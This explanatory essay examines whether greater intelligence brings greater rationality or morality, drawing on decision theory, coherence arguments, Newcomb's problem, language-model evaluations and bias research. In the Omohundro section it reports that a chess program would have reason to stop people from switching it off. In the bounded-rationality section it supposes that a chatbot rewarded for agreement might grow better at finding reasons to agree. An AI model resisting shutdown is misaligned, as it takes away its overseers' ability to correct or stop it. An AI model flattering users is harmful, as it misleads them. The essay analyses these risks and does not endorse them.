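# Are more intelligent systems necessarily more rational or morally better than humans?

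## What do "intelligent", "rational" and "morally better" mean?

Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have all studied whether greater intelligence brings better reasoning and better conduct. Many people assume that a mind more intelligent than ours would make fewer mistakes and treat others better. The question has become practical now that engineers build AI systems that outperform people at a growing range of tasks.

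How well a system thinks is a separate question from what it aims for, and answering the first doesn't settle the second. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) discusses superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He writes that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, such a system could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but it would still be up to its designers to specify its original motivations.

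Bostrom wrote that better moral thinking is possible only to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. He added that artificial minds may easily avoid some human biases while running a higher risk of other mistakes, ones that "not even the most hapless human would make".

### Two senses of intelligence

Psychologists measure intelligence with tests. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first modern one, gave children 30 short tasks such as counting coins and comparing weights. Its successors cover abilities such as reasoning, vocabulary, working memory and spatial skill. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman named this pattern the g factor, with g for general intelligence. An IQ score compares a person with other people. Test-makers set the average at 100, and in the United States they commonly set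 one standard deviation at 15 points. The scores are stable over time and predict academic performance well, according to *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007).

A score relative to other humans is of little use for machines. Some of the test items are no use either, since remembering digits and doing sums once looked like hallmarks of intelligence and any computer now does both trivially. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, wanted a sense of the word that would apply to anything at all. They collected psychologists' definitions, kept what those had in common, and concluded that intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. They also gave it a formula:

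Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance in decisions, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, that motivates this weighting. The reward comes from outside the agent, and the formula measures how much of it the agent collects, not whether it is worth pursuing.

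Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many situations. Psychologists estimate it in people with cognitive tests. For AI models, the practical substitute is capability, meaning how well a model performs on difficult tasks. These two senses are close enough to use the same word for both.

AI capability is roughly one thing, in the way that g suggests human intelligence is. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied the statistical method behind g to the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, likewise finds that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, though one model may be better than another at coding and worse at handling images. *A Definition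 of AGI* (2025) scored models on ten abilities from a leading theory of human cognition. GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, reached 57% overall, up from 27% for GPT-4 (2023), but its scores were uneven in a way that would be very strange in a person, with ten points on two of the abilities and zero on another.

Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. This complicates attempts to learn about intelligence by comparing models, because the more capable model is usually newer, and newer models also differ in their data and in how they were trained to behave.

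### What rationality asks of beliefs, actions and goals

Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that are commensurate with the available evidence, and instrumental rationality as taking the appropriate action given one's goals and beliefs. Stanovich (2018), in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, relays a shorter version: "what is true and what to do". A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from either standard. Economists define instrumental rationality more precisely as maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

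The philosopher Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no steps at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses the case of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, believing it is gin, to show that a person's desires, beliefs and intentions can fit together perfectly while she has no good reason to do what she intends. If the bottle was labelled petrol, she was epistemically irrational because she ignored the evidence. She was merely unlucky if it was labelled gin, and neither her epistemic nor her instrumental rationality failed.

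Some philosophers hold a stronger view, that certain goals are irrational however well the agent pursues them. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational even if the man plans flawlessly around it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes no side on that and says only that such a man need not be unintelligent. David Hume is usually cited for the opposing view. He held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched makes no error of reason, as long as the preference does not rest on a false belief.

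How closely rationality and morality are connected depends on whether reasons for action come from the agent's own desires or from what is independently valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. On the desire-based view he ought to press it, but on the value-based view he presumably ought not to. The desire-based view implies that people can refuse to act morally without being irrational whenever acting morally would not serve their ends. On the value-based view, an agent that responded fully to its reasons would also have better goals. Almost everyone accepts the epistemic and instrumental standards of rationality, but the standard for goals remains contested, and a study that counts biases does not address it.

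### When the definition settles the answer

Some disagreements about clever machines are really about words. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This definition settles the half of the question about rationality, because it makes a more intelligent agent more instrumentally rational by definition. No experiment could show otherwise, and we learn nothing from it about people with high IQs or any actual AI model.

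Bostrom's definition of intelligence suits a paper that tries to predict what powerful systems would do, because skill at reaching goals is a large part of what makes a system powerful. Bostrom also allows that a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. But readers can go wrong if they apply the paper's conclusion to intelligence in another sense.

The psychologist David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became standard, included the ability to "think rationally" in his definition of intelligence. Many other definitions mention good judgement or adaptive behaviour. Yet Stanovich points out that the common tests do not assess judgement and decision-making. Someone who relies on such a definition will conclude that a high scorer is rational, even though the test did not measure rationality.

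A definition of intelligence can also include morality. In *Intelligence and Moral Development*, Fair and Fasko (2025) discuss a broad conception on which intelligence is shown mainly by getting right answers. They suggest that whatever helps people reach better answers in ethics would contribute to their moral development. Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence requires it to excel at "general wisdom", among other things. If wisdom includes treating people well, then a superintelligence is good by definition, and the only remaining question is whether anything engineers build would meet that definition.

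Measuring intelligence and rationality with separate tests avoids this problem. This is fairly easy with people, who can take an IQ test and then a separate set of decision problems. The two are harder to separate in AI models. Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's set stand in for paid professional work or tasks of many steps, and a model that cannot pick suitable means to an end will do badly on them. Capability therefore already includes some instrumental rationality. Open questions include whether a capable model is as confident as its evidence warrants, and whether it makes the same choice when someone rewords the problem.

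### Knowing, wanting and doing

Being morally better includes knowing what is right, wanting to do it, and doing it. A financial adviser could teach the firm's ethics course, explain exactly why it is wrong to sell a confused widower a pension he does not need, and still sell him one that afternoon without reluctance. The adviser would come top in a written test of moral knowledge, but neither wants to do what is right nor does it.

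Fair and Fasko report a similar division in psychology. Some researchers who study moral development emphasise reasoning, others feeling, and others behaviour. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Researchers can observe what an AI model does but must infer what, if anything, it wants. A model can also produce good outputs for bad reasons. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, its researcher May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and other universities argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current tests fall short of proving moral competence in AI models. They use "moral competence" to mean producing morally appropriate outputs on the basis of the morally relevant considerations, whereas moral performance requires only the outputs. The difference matters most in cases the tests did not cover. A model that gives acceptable answers about organ transplants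 because it recognises the phrasing may give terrible ones to a hospital that phrases its questions differently.

Judging whether a system is morally better also requires choosing whose standard to use. Stanovich warns against treating a clash of values as a failure of thinking. People's values affect how much income inequality they think a country should tolerate, and how much economic growth they think it should give up to limit warming. Those who think everyone else would agree with them if only they were more intelligent or more rational are displaying what Stanovich calls myside bias, the habit of judging and producing arguments in favour of what one already believes. Researchers who score machines can make the same mistake if they count agreement with their own politics as moral progress. Tests are easier to justify when they measure conduct that nearly everyone condemns, such as cheating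 or lying for gain.

### Guarantees, tendencies and today's systems

The claim that intelligence makes an agent rational, or makes it good, could mean that every highly intelligent agent must have that quality. A weaker claim is that intelligence tends to produce the quality. The narrowest claim covers only the AI systems that current training methods produce.

The claim that intelligence guarantees rationality or moral goodness needs very different evidence from the claim that it tends to accompany them. A single coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes a guarantee. Philosophers debate Bostrom's orthogonality thesis at this level, asking whether more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An imaginary counterexample doesn't refute a tendency, however. Bostrom makes the related point in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and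 goal may be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. Establishing a tendency requires statistics over many agents of a specified kind, because a correlation among university students may not hold for humans in general, let alone for machines.

Testing the claim about present AI systems requires measuring those systems, and the results can quickly go out of date because a change in training could reverse them. The claim might also be true for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. If developers work on capability and good conduct at the same time, the two will rise together whether or not one causes the other.

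### Language models and two games

Most of the evidence on AI comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. The text contains good and bad reasoning, and descriptions of kindness and cruelty. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, and solutions that a computer verifies as correct. Some of this later training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. None of these stages adds only intelligence, so a newer model may behave better simply because its designers specified better behaviour,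 as Bostrom's remark suggests.

To see how people and models treat others, researchers often use a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. The usual payoffs, in points, are these:

| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
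|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Player A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Over many rounds, even a selfish player can do well by cooperating, because defecting now may lead the other player to stop cooperating later.

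The public goods game poses a similar problem for a group. Suppose four players start with 100 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, whatever each one gave. A contribution of 100 becomes 200 and returns 50 to each player, so the giver loses 50 while the group gains 100. If everyone gives everything, each player finishes with 200. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three finish with 150 each and the fourth with 250.

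Choices in these games can be hard to interpret. In a single round, defecting is instrumentally rational for a player who wants only points for itself, and giving is just as rational for a player who wants the group to prosper. If more intelligent players defect more often, they may be reasoning better about the same selfish goal, or they may have more selfish goals, and we cannot tell which from their choices alone. Cooperation is also not always admirable. For example, two firms that fix prices are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense.

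## Does decision theory imply that a smarter agent must be rational?

Decision theory gives some reason to expect a very capable agent to be consistent, but a weaker reason than many writers on AI have supposed. It gives no reason to expect the agent to have any particular goals. Both points come from mathematics dating back to the 1940s.

### What it takes to have a utility function

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, worked out what an agent's preferences have to be like for it to count as maximising expected utility. They looked at preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain outcome is also a lottery, with only one entry. They laid down four conditions, or axioms:

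- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same holds at any other odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. No outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every risk of it, however tiny.

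Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose Maria prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, and prefers either to staying at home. She is indifferent between Oslo for certain and a 70% chance of Rome with a 30% chance of staying at home. If we give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, Oslo must get 0.7. This settles many of her other choices. For example, an even chance of Oslo or home has an expected utility of 0.35, so she has to prefer a 40% chance of Rome with a 60% chance of home, which has an expected utility of 0.4.

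The theorem doesn't explain why Maria, or anyone else, should satisfy the axioms in the first place. That takes a separate argument.

### Losing money by going in circles

The usual argument is that agents that violate the axioms can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. After three swaps the agent has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it works because the agent's preferences violate transitivity.

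The Dutch book is the version of this argument for beliefs. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and also a 60% chance of no rain, should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and exactly one will pay, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A bookmaker can set up a sure loss of this kind if and only if the person's degrees of belief break the rules of probability. The argument doesn't address what the person should want.

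In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used these arguments to predict that a system able to improve itself would converge on the kind of agent von Neumann described, whatever its initial design. He explains why in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Anything an agent does uses space, time, matter or energy. Omohundro calls a flaw, such as circular preferences, a "vulnerability" if it makes the agent use these resources with no benefit by its own standards. An agent that finds such a flaw in itself has an incentive to remove it, and he says that an agent with none left must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

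One of Omohundro's examples is a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution would have weeded this out if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but evolution corrects only for situations that arise. A self-improving system could look for its weaknesses in advance. Omohundro therefore expected classical economic theory to describe AIs much better than it describes people.

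This argument is about self-improvement, which is different from intelligence. An agent can be very good at its work and still be unable to inspect or rewrite its own preferences. It may also find that fixing them isn't worth the effort. Someone with circular preferences among three brands of jam loses nothing if no trader exploits them. The evidence from people is mixed. In the comments on *AI prediction case study 5*, a blog post that examines Omohundro's argument, one reader notes that Omohundro cites people who want to improve themselves as support, and says that people who don't want to should then count against him. Another replies that those people may be maximising utility under constraints that an AI would not face. That reply defends the theory but makes it hard to see what behaviour could refute it.

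### Preferences with gaps

Omohundro's conclusion became a common premise in arguments about the dangers of AI. Writers said that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent which does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it in some way and better in none. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 paper by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, examines the theorems usually cited and concludes that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not deal with losses, and the Dutch book theorems concern only beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what it was supposed to establish.

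Thornley mainly challenges completeness. You may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of banknotes would make you prefer that pile. But you may well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

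A trader could seemingly exploit this gap. You start with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers you the album for both, and you accept because you don't mind the swap. The trader then offers you the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album. You don't mind that swap either, so you accept and have given up a dollar for nothing.

Thornley replies that your preferences never forced you to make both swaps. You could have a policy of never choosing something worse than an option you have already turned down. You turned down the egg with a dollar, so you would now refuse the egg without one and keep the album. This policy never requires you to act against a preference, and it protects you from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. Thornley's proof assumes that your firm preferences are transitive, that you know in advance which trades are coming, and that you can think ahead.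 If you lacked that knowledge or foresight, your losses would not necessarily show a defect in your preferences.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended money-pump arguments for all four axioms in a 2022 book. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so options it turned down earlier are irrelevant. That would make Thornley's policy irrational. Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but the argument about AI is a prediction, and it holds only if advanced systems ignore the options they turned down. It is hard to see why they would, since remembering those options saves them money. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

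Readers disputed Thornley's post, including its title. One proved a small theorem in reply: if an agent always has a price for switching between two situations, and no series of trades can return it to its starting point at a loss, then its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having non-circular preferences is much less than maximising expected utility. Another reader answered that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other arguments from exploitable bets. A third position, which Thornley shares, is that coherence was never enough to show that AI is dangerous, and that other arguments are needed to show why an AI would pursue goals at all.

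Thornley seems to be right about the logic. The simple money pump argument still holds, so we can expect an agent that is capable, well informed and able to change itself not to pay $3 to end up with what it started with, but we cannot conclude that it has a utility function. Gaps in an agent's preferences may also not be a defect that intelligence would cure. Many thoughtful people could not rank a life as a surgeon against a life as a composer, and a slightly higher salary for the surgeon wouldn't help them decide.

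### Consistent about what?

Another difficulty affects even the money pump. A tourist who pays $10 to ride a Ferris wheel ends up exactly where she started, $10 poorer. Nobody thinks she is irrational, because she wanted the ride. We could likewise say that the agent that paid $3 for three swaps enjoys swapping.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, generalises the point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Suppose an agent can have preferences over entire histories of the universe, and not only over what it owns at the end. A robot that only twitches then maximises expected utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. The same is true of a rock, or of the bird at the bumper. If every possible behaviour counts as coherent, knowing that a superintelligent machine will be coherent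 doesn't help us predict what it will do.

Defenders of coherence arguments have answered that this shows only that we should choose the outcomes sensibly. If an agent has preferences over things like money, territory or the number of patients cured, it can waste them, and the theorems rule out a good deal of behavior. Katja Grace, who also writes on AI risk, argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an agent that already cares about such things has a reason to pursue them more consistently. This is a fair answer, but it assumes that the agent cares about outcomes of that sort, which the theorems don't establish. A language model trained to answer questions politely may not care about such outcomes, or about anything at all.

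Even with sensible outcomes, coherence places almost no limit on which goals an agent has. If an agent satisfies the four axioms, then a second agent whose utilities are the first's multiplied by minus one also satisfies them, and it ranks everything in the reverse order. So for every perfectly coherent agent that wants people to flourish, there could be an equally coherent one that wants them to suffer.

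Omohundro accepted this. In the talk he describes rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility", and says that a wealth-seeking one would spend its resources on earning money and an altruistic one on trying to create world peace. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he warns that even a system with harmless goals may behave harmfully unless its designers take care. For example, a program whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

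### When thinking is expensive

The axioms describe an agent that has already worked out everything it needs to know. Real agents need time and energy to work things out. Chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so in principle a player could find a perfect move by examining every way the game could continue. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games, far more than any physical computer could examine. Chess programs use shortcuts instead, and they now beat every human player.

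Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research, argued in the 1950s that a theory of rational choice should take these limits into account. He called this bounded rationality. For example, someone selling a house cannot compare every offer that might come in. Simon suggested that people in this position set a price they consider good enough and accept the first offer that reaches it, which he called satisficing. Accepting that offer may be wise even if a better one would have come a month later.

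Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed the idea further in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They ask how a mind should think to make the best use of limited time and computing power, and they argue that such a mind would show some of the same cognitive biases as people, such as anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to the number the person started from.

Suppose, for example, that your first guess at some quantity is 40 too low, and each step of thought halves the remaining error. Each unit of error costs you $1, and each step costs $2. The first four steps save $20, $10, $5 and $2.50. A fifth would save only $1.25, so you should stop after four, with an estimate that is still 2.5 too low. Everyone who starts low will end up low, which is a bias by the usual standard, even though they all stopped at the right time.

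Now suppose thinking becomes twenty times cheaper, at 10 cents a step. The optimal number of steps is then eight, and the error falls to about 0.16. If you then move on to a problem in which every step needs twenty times as much work, the error goes back up to 2.5. More intelligent agents generally take on harder problems, so we should expect this kind of bias to keep reappearing on problems near the limit of their abilities.

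The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a different objection to treating shortcuts as errors. He argues that simple rules sometimes predict better than complex ones, even when there is unlimited time to think. One such rule is take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, you consider the most reliable clue first, such as whether one of them is the national capital. If that clue distinguishes them, you go with it and ignore everything else; otherwise, you move on to the next most reliable clue.

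Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared the take-the-best rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 real-world problems. Regression did slightly better on the data used to set up the methods, getting 77% of comparisons right against 75% for take-the-best. On new data, take-the-best got 71% right and regression 68%. A flexible method fitted to a small sample picks up both the real pattern and chance features that don't recur in new data.

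Investment is a more extreme case. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) tested 14 methods of choosing a portfolio against dividing money equally among all available assets, and found that none did consistently better. They estimated that with 25 assets, the classic optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division.

These investors lacked data, so a faster computer would not have helped them. A more intelligent investor might have noticed this and divided the money equally. Intelligence may therefore still help in Gigerenzer's cases, but they show that we can't identify irrational choices just by checking whether someone used all the available information.

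More computing power should therefore reduce errors caused by stopping early, such as anchoring, overlooked options and slips in probability calculations, at least on problems of fixed difficulty. It should help much less with errors caused by scarce data, and it may not help at all with errors caused by an agent's goals or training. If developers reward a chatbot for agreeing with its users, more computing power might just make it better at finding reasons to agree.

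### Two boxes

Nearly everyone agrees that wasting $3 is irrational, but experts disagree about what rationality requires in some other cases. The best-known disagreement is over Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

You see a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what you will do. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both.

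Evidential decision theory tells you to choose the act that would be the best news about what you are going to get. If you take only the opaque box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, and if you take both, the predictor has probably foreseen that too. The expected values are:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. Causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, evaluates an act by its effects, not by the evidence it provides. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. If q is the probability that the money is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever q is.

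People who take one box point out that they end up rich. People who take both reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, just as someone could offer a fortune to anyone who believes that two and two make five. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick thought both arguments seemed valid.

Philosophers still disagree after more than half a century of argument. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, the most popular answer was to take both boxes, chosen by about 39%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues for taking both, and also that the problem is less far-fetched than it looks, because the predictor need not be nearly perfect. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

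Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject both theories. In 2017 they proposed functional decision theory, which says you should choose as if you were choosing the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you. They therefore take one box. They disagree with evidential decision theory about cases like the smoking lesion, in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking is harmless. On a simple reading of evidential decision theory, you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene. Causal and functional decision theorists say you may as well smoke, since abstaining won't change your genes.

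The disagreement matters for machines because AI researchers aim to build systems that make instrumentally rational decisions, as Oesterheld (2019) observes in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. Copies of one AI model also predict each other well, so situations like Newcomb's could become common. A more intelligent agent would presumably be better at applying any of these theories, but until we know which theory is correct, we can't say which choices would make it more rational.

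### What more capable language models choose

Very capable models have converged to some extent on a decision theory. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what causal decision theory would recommend in a given case, and 130 about what the model itself favours. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models which did better on the factual questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the others.

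Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. Accuracy and agreement with evidential decision theory both rose when the models spent more computation on each answer. This is better evidence than a comparison between old and new models, because only the amount of computation changes.

The label "evidential" may be misleading, though. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that functional and evidential decision theory recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that they disagreed, and it chose functional decision theory's answer in 10.

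In one of those cases, an agent may be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. Paying would be good news, because it would mean there is no scandal, but it wouldn't prevent one. An agent that always refuses gets the letter only when the scandal has already happened. Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it also identified the problem and cited the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares and the answer they defend. So we can't tell how much of its choice came from reasoning and how much from training on the literature.

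Less formal tests suggest that the models' views are not very deep. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested seven leading models on Newcomb's problem in early 2026. All seven took one box when the large prize was $1,000,000, and only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes when it was cut to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the smaller prize makes one box worth about $991 on the evidential calculation and both boxes about $1,010, so all three theories favour taking both. Grok calculated roughly the right figures and still took one box. The post calls this the more principled choice, but it is hard to identify the principle. These were single conversations and the answers varied with the wording, so they are weak evidence about any particular model.

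A model that actually used evidential or functional decision theory should also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice. Pilot results in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* suggest that models cooperate in this game less often than they take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports that different model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational".

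Training can also change the answer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got 0. A defector facing a cooperator got 2, and the cooperator lost 1. The model attempted each problem 16 times. Each attempt was scored by how it would do against the other 15, and training reinforced the attempts that beat the group's average. If 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperator averages about 0.47 points and each defector 1.6. So training favours defection, even though each attempt would get 1 point if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

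After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that causal decision theory is correct, even when the question was purely abstract. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. The researchers chose a simplified set-up to make the effect easy to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But the result shows that rewards can change a model's answers about what is rational without anyone giving it a better argument. The tendency of capable models to take one box could also come from their training rather than from better reasoning, since much of the online writing about decision theory comes from communities that favour one-boxing.

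A system can also know decision theory without being consistent. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's factual questions correctly. The paper also tests whether models' stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, for instance whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Even the best models fell well short of full consistency.

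## Do more intelligent people avoid cognitive biases?

On average, more intelligent people make fewer errors on tests of rational thinking. Their advantage is moderate, and for some biases psychologists have found little or none. Much of the evidence comes from problems that tend to lead people into particular mistakes.

### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

The most famous of these problems comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that the economist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

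A high IQ doesn't guarantee the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem, even though the arithmetic is simple. Stanovich and West point out that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, 10 cents. Even at MIT, fewer than half of Frederick's volunteers got all three questions on his test right.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who began the systematic study of cognitive biases in the 1970s, wrote a problem about a woman called Linda, who cares deeply about discrimination and social justice and has taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If 5 in 100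 women like Linda are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are feminists, she has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

A wrong answer can stay tempting even to someone who knows it is wrong. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who understood the problem but wrote that "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", telling him to read the description again.

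A third kind of problem tests for framing effects, in which people's choices depend on how the options are worded. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same.

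### Which biases intelligence reduces

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included the conjunction fallacy, framing, anchoring, the sunk-cost effect (the tendency to continue something because one has already spent money on it), and preferences for certainty that violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

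A further experiment found that more able people did tend to avoid some biases, including probability matching. Suppose a lamp shows red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time, in random order, and you win a dollar for each correct guess. Many people guess red about 70% of the time. They are right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of guesses, but would be right on 70% if they always guessed red.

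Another is a bias on the four-card task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, D, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Most people correctly choose the A, and many add the 4, which matches the wording of the rule. The correct second card is the 7, because an A on its other side would refute the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

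Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share between 4% and 12% of their variation.

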